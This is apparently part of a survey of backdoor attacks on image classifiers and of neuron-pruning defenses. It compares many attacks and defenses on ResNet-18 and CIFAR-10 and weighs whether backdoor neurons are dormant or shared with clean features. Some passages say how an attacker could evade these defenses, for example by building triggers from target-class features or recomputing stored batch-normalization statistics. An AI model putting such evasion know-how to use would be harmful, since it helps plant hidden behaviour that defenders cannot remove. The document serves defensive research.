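Another approach compares the network's internal representations of triggered images and clean target-class images. If a trigger works by activating features that the target class normally uses, the two should be similar. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports this comparison for eight attacks on CIFAR-10. The attacks poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the training images, just enough to succeed about 90% of the time.

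The method first learns a mask $v$ for the target class, with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature. The mask keeps features that are enough to classify clean target images and leaves out features that classify them badly. For a triggered image $z$ from another class and a clean target image $x$, the overlap is

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{S(z) \cdot (v \odot S(x))}{\|S(z)\|\,\|v \odot S(x)\|}\right)$$

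where $S$ gives a layer's features and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The score is 1 if the features point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. The table gives averages for an early layer and for the 17th, the last convolutional layer. The last two columns are baselines without a trigger.

| Attack | Triggered vs. target, layer 5 | Triggered vs. target, layer 17 | Other classes vs. target, layer 17 | Target vs. target, layer 17 |
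|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Single pixel | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Faint patch | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| WaNet | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Input-aware | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Bpp | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

Bpp, which subtly reduces the number of colors in an image, has the highest overlap, followed by the input-aware attack. The faint patch has the lowest. (The paper calls it "blend", but it is a 3 × 3 patch, not a picture laid over the whole image.)

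Images from other classes already have an overlap of 0.24 to 0.39 with the target class, because animals and vehicles have many features in common, so an overlap of 0.3 doesn't by itself show substantial sharing. For six of the eight attacks, adding the trigger made images slightly less similar to the target class. The network still classified them as the target class, so these triggers probably worked through features that it doesn't rely on to recognize clean target images. The trigger closed about 79% of the gap between other classes and the target class with Bpp, and about 68% with the input-aware attack.

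Those two attacks aren't ordinary data poisoning in their original form, because the input-aware attack trains a trigger generator together with the classifier and Bpp adds an adversarial training step. Both were also run on a different variant of ResNet-18 from the one used for most of the other attacks. The variant can't by itself explain the rise in last-layer overlap, because WaNet used it too and showed no such rise. It may explain the higher overlap in the middle layers, which was 0.46 to 0.53 for all three attacks and 0.17 to 0.31 for the other five. Clean target images were also more similar to each other in those three networks.

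An attacker who only poisons the training data can create overlap by building the trigger from target-class features. In one test, the target class was "dog" and the trigger was a random piece of a dog's face, blended into images of other classes. As the blending got stronger, the overlap rose from 0.40 to 0.64, close to the 0.67 between clean dog images, and attack success rose from 88.3% to 100%. But strongly blended images contain part of a dog, so a network without a backdoor might also classify some of them as dogs.

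### Splitting the last layer with a mask

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also used a mask but got nearly the opposite ranking. Their mask covers the 8,192 features that enter the final classification layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They searched for a small mask whose features classify clean images well while the features outside it classify them badly. The features outside the mask should then belong to the backdoor.

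| Attack | Share of features in the mask (%) | Clean loss using features inside | Clean loss using features outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 28 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blend | 25 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| WaNet | 90 | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| Input-aware | 96 | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| Bpp | 87 | 0.09 | 2.80 |

For BadNets and Blend, the features outside the mask classified clean images almost as well as those inside, so the search found no part of the layer specific to the backdoor. Xu and colleagues conclude that these backdoors have weak features that are hard to separate from clean ones, whereas the features of WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack stand out.

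The high losses for those three attacks are weaker evidence than they look. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The losses for WaNet and the input-aware attack are close to that, so the features outside the mask may carry no information. Only Bpp's loss of 2.80 suggests that they favor wrong answers. When Xu and colleagues dropped the penalty on the mask's size, the BadNets mask grew to 98% of the layer and the loss outside it rose to 2.17. They attribute that rise to the small number of features left outside, and the same could be true of WaNet and the input-aware attack. The search also uses no triggered images, so it can't show which features respond to the trigger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed mask doesn't always line up with clean and backdoor features.

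This disagreement affects the argument over whether sharing protects a backdoor from fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned similar networks on clean data, success rates fell below 5% for WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack, but stayed at 87.8% for BadNets and 99.99% for Blend. The backdoors that were mixed with clean features according to the masks survived, as Min and colleagues would predict. But the two backdoors that were most mixed according to overlap with the target class were among those that fine-tuning removed, which fits the view of Liu and colleagues. Which view these results support therefore depends on how entanglement is measured.

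### Clean content in poisoned images

In *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for entanglement in how easily a network learns a trigger. They trained a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10 and limited which images the attacker could poison. If the network learned to rely on the trigger alone, the choice of poisoned images shouldn't matter.

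For the same number of poisoned images, the attack worked best when they came from every class, less well when they all came from one class other than the target, and worst when they all came from the target class and kept their correct labels. Li, Sun and colleagues attribute this to the network using everything in a poisoned image, including its ordinary content. If every poisoned image is a frog labeled "fish", the network can learn that a frog with the trigger is a fish, which helps the attack less when the trigger later appears on a truck. If every poisoned image really is a fish, its ordinary content already predicts the label, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn the trigger.

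Limited data also hurt Blend more than BadNets, although the two worked about equally well without limits. Li, Sun and colleagues think this is because Blend's trigger is itself an ordinary picture, so its features are more like those of clean images. But Blend's trigger made up only 15% of each pixel's value, while the BadNets patch replaced the pixels it covered, so the difference could come from trigger strength. Li, Sun and colleagues also made heat maps of which parts of an image influenced a backdoored network's answer, and these differed a lot between images with the same trigger.

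Their most direct evidence comes from changing the clean content. Before poisoning the images, they added faint noise chosen so that CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, could no longer tell the classes apart. They report that this made existing triggers more effective when the attacker had limited data, so clean content seems to interfere with learning a trigger.

None of these experiments quantifies overlap or examines individual neurons. A backdoor neuron can also depend on clean features without being used in the clean task itself. For example, a neuron that fires only for frogs with the trigger depends on frog features but is inactive on every clean image. It would fit the dormant-neuron premise, even though the earlier neurons that supply its frog features would be shared.

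### The same neurons in different directions

Two tasks can use all the same neurons and still be easy to tell apart, because each task can depend on a different combination of the neurons' outputs. Suppose a layer has two neurons with outputs $p$ and $q$. The network predicts "airplane", the attacker's target, if $p - q - 2$ is positive. Otherwise, it predicts "cat" if $p + q - 6$ is positive and "dog" if it isn't.

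| Image | $p$ | $q$ | $p + q - 6$ | $p - q - 2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 4 | 2 | −2 | Cat |
| Dog | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | Dog |
| Cat with trigger | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Airplane |
| Dog with trigger | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 | Airplane |

The difference between a cat and a dog lies along the direction (1, 1), because both outputs rise or fall together. The trigger raises $p$ and lowers $q$, so it moves the image along (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular because their dot product, 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1), is 0. Both neurons are active on all clean images and respond to the trigger.

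Pruning can't separate the two tasks here. Removing $p$, with or without $q$, stops the attack but makes the network classify every image as a dog. Removing only $q$ leaves the attack working perfectly and makes the network classify clean cats as airplanes. Clean accuracy is 50% in all three cases.

A defender who can edit directions can remove the backdoor completely and keep every clean answer correct by replacing both outputs with their average, $(p + q)/2$. This gives 4 and 4 for any cat and 2 and 2 for any dog, with or without the trigger. Removing neurons alone cannot separate the backdoor from the clean task.

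The other measures also fall short in this example. Removing $p$ raises both losses, so $p$ counts as a hybrid filter. Removing $q$ raises only the clean loss, so $q$ counts as a clean filter, even though the trigger changes $q$ as much as it changes $p$. A cat image's activations with and without the trigger have a cosine similarity of 0.89, which suggests heavy overlap. But most of that similarity comes from the background activity the two neurons share, and the trigger shifts the activations at right angles to the feature that tells cats from dogs.

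### Angles between clean and backdoor gradients

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, measured directions in the space of the network's weights instead of its activations. They averaged the loss gradient over a batch of clean images and over a batch of triggered ones. Each gradient has an entry for every weight in the network. Writing $g_c$ for the clean gradient and $g_b$ for the backdoor gradient, the angle between them is

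$$\arccos \frac{g_b \cdot g_c}{\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|}$$

They did this for 13 attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and treated an angle of about 70° as orthogonal. The table shows eight of the attacks after 100 passes through the training data, and how often each still worked after fine-pruning.

| Attack | Trigger | Angle | Attack success after fine-pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 78.8° | 1.5 |
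| Lira | Learned, invisible noise | 72.8° | 60.4 |
| Blend | Faint overlaid picture | 72.6° | 5.9 |
| SIG | Stripes | 72.2° | 79.1 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 65.4° | 1.9 |
| Instagram | Photo filter | 62.4° | 0.6 |
| Reflection | Faint reflection | 61.0° | 99.9 |
| Composite | Combination of ordinary features | 43.0° | 91.3 |

If the clean task and the backdoor depended on entirely different weights, every weight would have a zero in at least one of the two gradients, and the angle between them would be exactly 90°. No attack reached 90°, so each backdoor shares some weights with the clean task. Even an angle of 90° wouldn't prove that the tasks use separate neurons, because the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles although each has nonzero entries for both weights.

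Orthogonal is also a loose description of a 70° angle. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions are almost always within a tenth of a degree of 90°. The BadNets angle of 78.8° corresponds to a cosine of 0.19, so the gradients point partly in the same direction. A small training step that lowers the clean loss should then also lower the backdoor loss slightly, which strengthens the backdoor. This is another reason fine-tuning on clean data might fail to remove it.

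Zhang and colleagues argue that pruning works best when the angle is large, because the network then keeps backdoor neurons apart from clean ones. The results support this only in part. Four of the 13 attacks still worked more than 60% of the time after fine-pruning. Reflection and Composite had the two smallest angles, as the argument predicts, but Lira and SIG had angles above 72°. (The paper's text lists SIG among the attacks below 65°, while its table gives 72.16°.)

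The poisoning rate made almost no difference to the angle. For a patch trigger, the angle was 77.9° when 1% of the training images were poisoned and 80.2° when half were. Fine-pruning reduced attack success to 1.3% and 1.0%, respectively. These results fit poorly with the claim in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning* that backdoor neurons blend in with clean ones at poisoning rates of 1% or less. An angle computed over all the weights may be too coarse to detect a change in a few filters, but fine-pruning's success at the 1% rate is harder to reconcile with the claim.

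The attacker's choice of task had a much larger effect. Zhang and colleagues trained some backdoors to work on only one class of image, so that a trigger might make the network classify cats as frogs without affecting other classes. The angles fell to between 47° and 53° for patch, Blend and WaNet triggers. After fine-pruning, the patch attack still succeeded 50.1% of the time for cats to frogs, compared with 7.2% for airplanes to cars and 9.1% for horses to trucks. A network with this kind of backdoor has to recognize the cat before it responds to the trigger, whereas a trigger that works on every class doesn't require the network to use the rest of the image. The features that identify cats therefore become part of the cat-to-frog backdoor.

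## Pruning rules that do not look for inactive neurons

A backdoor may survive fine-pruning because it is inseparable from the clean task or because the defender removed the wrong neurons. Pruning the same network again with a rule that ignores how active neurons are on clean inputs can help distinguish the two. If the new rule removes the backdoor and preserves clean accuracy, the backdoor was separable, and ranking neurons by activity had led the defender to prune the wrong ones. Researchers have proposed several such rules since 2021.

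### Perturbing and bounding the weights

Wu and Wang's *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* starts from the observation that small changes to a backdoored network's neurons can set off the backdoor without a trigger. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by separate factors, so that its output becomes

$$h_k = \phi\big((1+\delta_k)\, w_k \cdot a + (1+\xi_k)\, b_k\big)$$

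Here $a$ is the output of the previous layer, and $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ must stay between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Their values are chosen for all neurons together to maximize the loss on clean images. Under these perturbations, ResNet-18 networks with backdoors made more errors than a clean network did, and most of those errors were predictions of the attacker's target class.

Wu and Wang's explanation assumes dormant neurons, but their method doesn't need them. Take a neuron with $w \cdot a = 5$ and $b = -5$ on a clean image, so its output is 0. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the perturbation can raise the first term to 7 and shrink the second to −3, so the neuron outputs 4. A neuron with $w \cdot a = 7$ and the same bias is already active, with an output of 2. The same perturbation raises that output to 6.8, a slightly bigger increase. If both neurons push the network toward the target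 class, both will look suspicious.

To decide which neurons to prune, Wu and Wang give each one a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 and solve

$$\min_{m}\; \Big[\alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi}\, \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\, (1+\xi) \odot b\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on clean images. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, and the second makes it hard to disturb. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, used 500 clean images, and deleted every neuron whose mask ended below 0.2. (In networks with batch normalization, they perturb and mask the scale and shift that follow the normalization, because normalizing would cancel a change to the weights.) When they left out the second term, no mask came close to zero and the attack kept working.

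Channel Lipschitz pruning needs no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A trigger is a small change to the image that has a large effect on the answer, so Zheng and colleagues expected the channels that detect it to have high constants. Computing the exact constant is hard, but for channel $k$ of layer $l$ there is an upper bound:

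$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}} \le \sigma(W_k^{(l)}) \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(W^{(i)})$$

The spectral norm $\sigma(W)$ is the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer, so the defender only has to compare $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$ across channels and prune those more than $u$ standard deviations above the layer's average. In a ResNet-18 with a BadNets patch backdoor, most of the channels with extreme trigger-activated change also had abnormally high bounds.

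The bound leaves out the bias, which often determines whether a neuron is dormant. Two neurons with identical weights get the same score even if one has a bias of −5 and never fires on clean images while the other has a bias of +5 and always does.

The threshold also limits how much of a layer the defender can prune. By Cantelli's inequality, at most $1/(1+u^2)$ of any set of numbers can lie more than $u$ standard deviations above their average. At $u = 3$ that is 10%, or 51 channels in a layer of 512. If a backdoor could survive on some of the remaining channels, this rule wouldn't remove it, however high those channels' constants were.

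### Unlearning clean images

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, damage the network's clean performance on purpose to expose the backdoor. Their method has three steps:

1. Using 500 clean images, change the network's weights to raise its loss until its accuracy falls to that of random guessing.
2. Freeze the altered weights, give each filter a mask between 0 and 1, and adjust only the masks to lower the clean loss again.
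3. Return to the original network and delete the filters whose masks fell below a threshold, typically between 0.4 and 0.7.

After the first step, the altered network tends to give clean images the attacker's label, because the training damaged the clean features and left the backdoor mostly intact. Li, Lyu and colleagues think the second step then forces the network to reuse "dormant backdoor neurons" in place of the lost features. A simpler explanation is that some filters push the altered network toward the attacker's label, and turning those filters down lowers the clean loss.

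On either account, the backdoor filters must be active on clean images by the second step. A filter that outputs zero on every clean image has no effect on the clean loss, so its mask would not change. But unlearning has already changed the weights by then, so the method's success doesn't show whether these filters were active in the original network.

The first two steps are both necessary. Against the BadNets patch, skipping unlearning and only learning masks before pruning left attack success at 100%. Pruning straight after unlearning, without learning masks, stopped the attack but cut clean accuracy to 40.5%.

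Magnitude-based pruning also uses unlearning. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning*, Li, Jiang and Yi observe that filters with large weights usually matter more to clean accuracy, and that backdoor filters often break this pattern because some of their weights serve only the trigger. They therefore look for filters that are large for their clean importance, by adjusting masks $m_j$ between 0 and 1 to minimize

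$$\mathcal{L}(F_m) + \lambda \sum_j m_j \|\theta_j\|_2$$

where $F_m$ is the masked network and $\|\theta_j\|_2$ is the size of filter $j$'s weights. Suppose a backdoor filter has size 4 and a clean filter has size 1, and removing either would raise the clean loss by the same small amount. Keeping the backdoor filter costs four times as much, so its mask falls first.

This step was enough against simple attacks such as BadNets, but some newer attacks produce backdoor filters whose small weights make them resemble redundant filters. To expose these backdoor filters, Li, Jiang and Yi first make the network unlearn clean images with a penalty on large weights, so that clean filters shrink faster than backdoor filters. On the original network, they also learn another set of masks, with values between 1 and 2, that rise for filters that clean accuracy needs. They add the two masks for each filter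 and prune the 30 filters with the lowest totals. The most successful attacks against this defense were DFST, which uses a change of image style as its trigger and kept a success rate of 20.4%, and Lira, which kept 9.7%.

### Looking for two populations of images

*Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* uses the statistics of a neuron's values before the ReLU. Across many images, these values roughly follow a bell curve. In a backdoor neuron, the images with a trigger form a second bell curve with a different average. If a share $\rho$ of the training images have the trigger, the neuron's values follow the mixture

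$$(1-\rho)\,\mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2) + \rho\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu, \hat\sigma^2)$$

A defender who has the poisoned training set can detect this mixture without knowing which images are poisoned. The defender rescales each neuron's values to a variance of 1 and computes their differential entropy, which measures how unpredictable they are. Among distributions with a variance of 1, a bell curve has the highest entropy, 1.42. Suppose a neuron's values average 10 on the 10% of images that have the trigger and 0 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. After rescaling, their entropy is only 0.59. The defender prunes the neurons with unusually low entropy for their layer.

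A defender who has only the trained network and some clean images can instead use the average and variance that batch normalization stores for each channel, since poisoned training images affect both. The defender computes the same statistics on the clean images and measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the example, the stored average is 1 and the variance is 10, while clean images give an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The divergence is 0.75, whereas a neuron that ignores the trigger would have a divergence of about zero.

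Both scores depend on the gap between the neuron's activations on clean and triggered images, not on how active it is on clean images. If the two groups averaged 50 and 60 instead of 0 and 10, the neuron would be highly active on every clean image, but its entropy would still be 0.59 and its divergence 0.75.

Zheng and colleagues tested the batch normalization rule on seven backdoored CIFAR-10 networks. After pruning, attack success was 7.0% or less in all seven, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.9 points. Fine-pruning left four of the seven attacks with success rates between 67% and 99%. Ten clean images were enough for the batch normalization rule to work against BadNets, Blend and one clean-label attack. An attacker who controls training could probably defeat the rule by recomputing the stored statistics on clean images before releasing the network.

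### Twelve attacks, four pruning defenses

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* has the widest comparison on a single set of networks. Xu, Liu and colleagues planted twelve existing backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, by default poisoning 5% of the training images. They then applied fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP) and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP). They gave fine-pruning 5% of the clean training data, ANP and RNP 1%, and CLP none.

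Seven of the attacks are new here or differ from earlier versions. Blend overlays random noise instead of a picture. AdvDoor's trigger is faint noise, optimized to make a trained network predict the target class. LC and Narcissus are clean-label attacks. Adap-blend gives some triggered training images their correct labels to keep the network from learning too simple a link between the trigger and the target class. SSDT works only on images from chosen classes. DFBA edits one neuron in each layer except the last, without training.

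Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success, in percent.

| Attack | No defense | Fine-pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.1 / 100 | 92.4 / 71.7 | 91.6 / 1.1 | 89.0 / 49.0 | 84.0 / 13.8 |
| Blend | 94.4 / 100 | 93.1 / 100.0 | 93.6 / 0.3 | 90.3 / 0.5 | 94.6 / 58.0 |
| AdvDoor | 94.0 / 100 | 93.4 / 98.7 | 91.5 / 28.8 | 89.2 / 6.1 | 90.2 / 44.6 |
| LC | 94.3 / 100 | 92.2 / 93.6 | 91.0 / 24.4 | 91.0 / 0.4 | 82.7 / 33.6 |
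| Narcissus | 93.6 / 99.6 | 93.5 / 96.5 | 89.8 / 49.2 | 93.2 / 97.8 | 91.1 / 94.6 |
| Adap-blend | 92.7 / 99.7 | 92.1 / 95.5 | 86.5 / 67.7 | 92.5 / 99.6 | 78.6 / 1.6 |
| DFST | 95.2 / 100 | 94.8 / 93.8 | 94.6 / 3.7 | 92.4 / 3.5 | 93.3 / 12.7 |
| Bpp | 94.2 / 99.9 | 93.4 / 18.9 | 93.0 / 3.0 | 93.4 / 1.9 | 92.2 / 5.8 |
| WaNet | 93.6 / 99.4 | 93.0 / 4.6 | 91.1 / 0.5 | 91.5 / 2.1 | 92.9 / 3.2 |
| Input-aware | 92.9 / 97.1 | 92.0 / 1.2 | 92.8 / 0.7 | 92.2 / 0.7 | 92.7 / 0.4 |
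| SSDT | 93.7 / 90.3 | 93.4 / 0.8 | 93.9 / 0.6 | 93.7 / 1.2 | 94.0 / 3.3 |
| DFBA | 89.0 / 100 | 86.9 / 0.0 | 89.0 / 9.6 | 89.0 / 9.6 | 89.0 / 0.9 |

Fine-pruning left seven attacks with success rates above 70% and cut the other five to below 19%. Because fine-pruning also retrains the network, those five reductions are not clear evidence for the dormant-neuron premise. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the same networks without pruning them, using a fifth as much clean data, the success rates of these five attacks fell to between 0.7% and 10.1%. Pruning inactive neurons may therefore have contributed little or nothing to the reductions.

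In four of the seven failures (BadNets, Blend, LC and DFST), at least one other rule cut attack success below 4% and lowered clean accuracy by less than 3.5 points. Blend, the clearest case, worked on practically every image after fine-pruning but on only 0.33% after ANP, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.85 points. ANP and CLP delete neurons without retraining the rest, so these four backdoors were separable from clean features.

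The results for the other three backdoors are less clear. CLP nearly removed AdvDoor but lowered clean accuracy by 4.75 points, and RNP removed Adap-blend but lowered it by 14 points. No rule brought Narcissus's success rate below 49%. These backdoors may share more neurons with the clean task, or the rules may have picked the wrong neurons.

If the neurons that ANP removed from the Blend network had been the least active ones in the last convolutional layer, fine-pruning should have removed them first. Fine-pruning's failure suggests that at least some of the neurons carrying the backdoor were active on clean images. But Xu and colleagues didn't report how active the neurons that ANP removed were, so the argument assumes that fine-pruning removed enough neurons and that the backdoor depended on neurons in the layer it pruned.

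### Did fine-pruning remove too few neurons?

Xu and colleagues ran fine-pruning with the code and default settings of the public benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024). Their appendix doesn't list the number of neurons they pruned, the layer or the rule for stopping. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points on average, and by 0.09 points for the Narcissus attack, so they may have been able to prune more. But fine-tuning after pruning can restore lost accuracy, so a small final loss doesn't prove that they pruned lightly.

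Fine-pruning's retraining step may also have been weak. Fine-tuning alone cut DFST's attack success rate to 2.1%, while fine-pruning left it at 93.8%. For BadNets, the rates were 44.0% with fine-tuning and 71.7% with fine-pruning. Deleting inactive neurons shouldn't make a backdoor so much harder to remove, so the two defenses probably used different fine-tuning settings. Weak retraining would explain why fine-pruning did worse than fine-tuning, but not why it did worse than ANP, which doesn't retrain.

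Li, Lyu and colleagues pruned much more heavily, removing neurons from the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 until clean accuracy, which initially averaged 93.5%, fell below 80%. Final clean accuracy averaged 85.8%, presumably because fine-tuning recovered some of the loss. The attack success rate still averaged 56.5% across twelve attacks, compared with 14.3% for ANP, which kept clean accuracy at 90.6%. Too little pruning is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

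Five papers tested fine-pruning and ANP on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 against some of the same attacks. Each cell gives the attack success rate, in percent, after fine-pruning and then after ANP.

| Paper | BadNets | Blend | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Neuron Pruning* | 5.3 / 0.5 | 65.4 / 0.5 | not tested | 20.7 / 0.9 |
| *Pre-activation Distributions* | 3.0 / 3.5 | 90.9 / 5.0 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 16.1 / 10.6 |
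| *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning* | 15.1 / 0.5 | 68.2 / 0.5 | 68.9 / 13.1 | 41.7 / 9.2 |
| *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning* | 25.3 / 1.1 | 76.4 / 0.9 | 69.7 / 8.9 | 39.0 / 1.5 |
| *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness* | 71.7 / 1.1 | 100.0 / 0.3 | 4.6 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.7 |

Blend survived fine-pruning in all five papers in the table, but its success rate after ANP was never above 5%. This is the best evidence in this comparison that ranking neurons by activity can miss a separable backdoor. But Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both used fine-pruning to reduce the success rate of a version of Blend to below 9%. Their trigger was an overlaid picture, while at least three of the five papers used random noise, and this difference may have changed which neurons the network used.

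For BadNets, the results range from 3% to 72% for the same kind of trigger, network and dataset. In four of the five papers, fine-pruning largely removed the backdoor. The 71.7% that Xu and colleagues report is therefore weak evidence about BadNets in general, and light pruning or weak retraining could explain much of it. The WaNet results vary almost as much, from 1% to 70%. Knowing which attack was used is therefore not enough to predict whether the backdoor can survive fine-pruning.

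### Did it prune the wrong layer?

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning* also notes that fine-pruning removes neurons only from the last convolutional layer, while ANP can remove them from any layer. A backdoor could therefore survive fine-pruning because the neurons it needs are in earlier layers, even if those neurons are dormant. This is easier in a ResNet, because a skip connection would still carry the output of earlier layers forward even if the entire last convolutional layer were deleted.

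The choice of which layer to prune can matter a great deal. Wu and Wang pruned a small network for handwritten digits and found that deleting two neurons in its second layer cut attack success to 0.43%, with clean accuracy at 99.04%. Deleting 150 neurons in the fully connected layer gave worse results on both measures, with attack success at 4.42% and clean accuracy at 92.48%.

Li, Lyu and colleagues tested this for the BadNets patch in ResNet-18 by restricting their masks to one of the network's four blocks at a time. In the last block, removing 55 neurons cut attack success from 100% to 6.5%, while clean accuracy rose from 93.4% to 93.6%. In the first block, removing 56 neurons cut attack success to 10.0%, but clean accuracy fell to 73.4%. The backdoor was therefore separable from clean features near the end of the network, where fine-pruning operates, and much less so near the start. But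 the last block contains several convolutional layers and fine-pruning uses only the final one, so the choice of layer may explain some of fine-pruning's failures.

Measuring activations directly avoids both problems. Veldanda and Garg (2020), in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, revisited the sunglasses backdoor from *Fine-Pruning* and varied ordinary training settings, including the learning rate, batch size, initial weights and optimizer. With some settings, clean faces also activated the backdoor neurons. Fine-pruning had completely removed the original backdoor, but it lowered the new version's success rate only from 99.98% to 95.97%. Clean accuracy stayed above 97%.

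This is the best evidence so far that a backdoor can use active neurons even when nobody prunes the network before training or adds a loss to mix clean and triggered features. But Veldanda and Garg were looking for settings that would break the assumption, so they show that it can fail under ordinary training but not how often it does.

They also tested fine-pruning on nine backdoored networks, covering digits, small photographs, traffic signs, faces and a clean-label attack on chip designs. Fine-pruning brought only the clean-label backdoor below their generous limit of 20% success. A Post-it note on traffic signs still worked 99.7% of the time, and a trigger that required both a yellow triangle and a red square still worked 99.6% of the time. They had tuned the training to make the attacks as effective as possible, which may have made the backdoors harder to prune.

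### How well the rules find backdoor neurons

A defender can remove a backdoor without identifying exactly which neurons carry it. Li, Lyu and colleagues counted how many neurons ANP and their own rule removed from the same networks. Against BadNets, ANP removed 94 of the roughly 4,800 neurons in ResNet-18 and their rule removed 41, and both left attack success at about 0.5% or less. Against Blend, ANP removed 42 and their rule removed 28. At least some of the neurons ANP removed probably did not carry the backdoor and were not needed for clean accuracy.

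The BadNets backdoor also had some redundancy. As Li, Lyu and colleagues raised their threshold, they recorded the following:

| Neurons pruned | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 93.4 |
| 11 | 95.5 | 92.8 |
| 23 | 81 | 92.8 |
| 41 | 0.2 | 92.2 |
| 75 | 0 | 91.2 |
| 178 | 0 | 86.9 |

The attack still worked most of the time after 23 neurons were pruned, but it collapsed before the count reached 41. Either the first 23 included few important backdoor neurons, or the other backdoor neurons could compensate for their loss until too few remained. After the collapse, pruning another 34 neurons lowered clean accuracy by only one point. A pruning rule can therefore succeed even if its ranking of neurons is fairly inaccurate.

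Localization tests suggest that the rankings are inaccurate. *BDefects4NN* (2024) is a collection of networks with backdoors planted in known neurons, so researchers can compare those neurons with the ones a method selects. The average localization score was only 17.64%. A backdoor planted in chosen neurons may behave differently from one whose location is not restricted during training, so these scores may not carry over to ordinary poisoned networks.

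Iwahana and colleagues used trigger-activated change (TAC) as the standard instead. Their coverage curves show how many of the highest-TAC neurons a defender has found after going through a given fraction of a ranking. A perfect ranking would put all of these neurons first, but defenders' rankings often agree poorly with TAC. Low coverage doesn't always mean a poor defense, though, because a defender can safely skip neurons that respond to the trigger but don't affect the network's output.

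Poor localization matters more when the attacker poisons few images. With the BadNets patch in 500 of the 50,000 training images, ANP left attack success at 75.8% and clean accuracy at 59.4%, while RNP left them at 5.3% and 84.8%. With 250 poisoned images, both rules ended the attack, but clean accuracy fell to 14.4% with ANP and 56.3% with RNP. Magnitude-based pruning removed most of a BadNets backdoor with the same number of poisoned images and lowered clean accuracy by only 6.6 points. The networks weren't identical, but the contrast suggests that much of the accuracy loss with ANP and RNP came from deleting the wrong neurons rather than from the backdoor being inseparable from the clean task.

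### What "active" means in backdoored networks

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes and Backdoor Activeness* that neurons in backdoored networks are more active than neurons in clean ones. They measure activity by how much the size of a neuron's gradient changes during unlearning, not by how large its output is, so this finding does not directly contradict the dormant-neuron premise.

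The two senses are related, because a large gradient on clean data means the neuron fires on at least some of it. But unlearning changes the weights, so a neuron that was dormant in the original network could start to fire partway through. The comparison is also between whole networks, and a backdoored network could have higher values overall even if its backdoor neurons were silent on clean images. The result fits better with backdoors that affect many neurons than with a small dormant group, but testing the premise would require measuring how the backdoor neurons respond to clean images.

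## Grond: a backdoor spread across many neurons

The four pruning rules left it unclear whether the AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend backdoors share neurons with the clean task. A further test by Xu, Liu and colleagues helps answer this. They deleted the neurons that responded most to the real trigger. This removed all ten existing backdoors they tested, with little loss of clean accuracy, but it did not work on Grond, an attack they designed themselves.

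### Deleting the neurons that respond most to the trigger

Xu and colleagues computed trigger-activated change (TAC) for the 512 neurons in the last block of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. In the backdoored networks, a few neurons had a much higher TAC than the rest. The researchers then zeroed the weights of every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and repeated this for a range of thresholds.

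The ten attacks, as labeled in the published version of the paper, were BadNets, Blend, WaNet, the input-aware attack, AdvDoor, Bpp, LC, Narcissus, SSDT and Adap-blend. For each one, some threshold gave high clean accuracy and low attack success. Xu and colleagues plot these results as curves without listing the values, so the exact loss in accuracy is unclear.

This is strong evidence for separability and resolves most of the doubt about the three difficult backdoors. Even for Narcissus, the last block contained a removable set of neurons that the four practical rules had missed.

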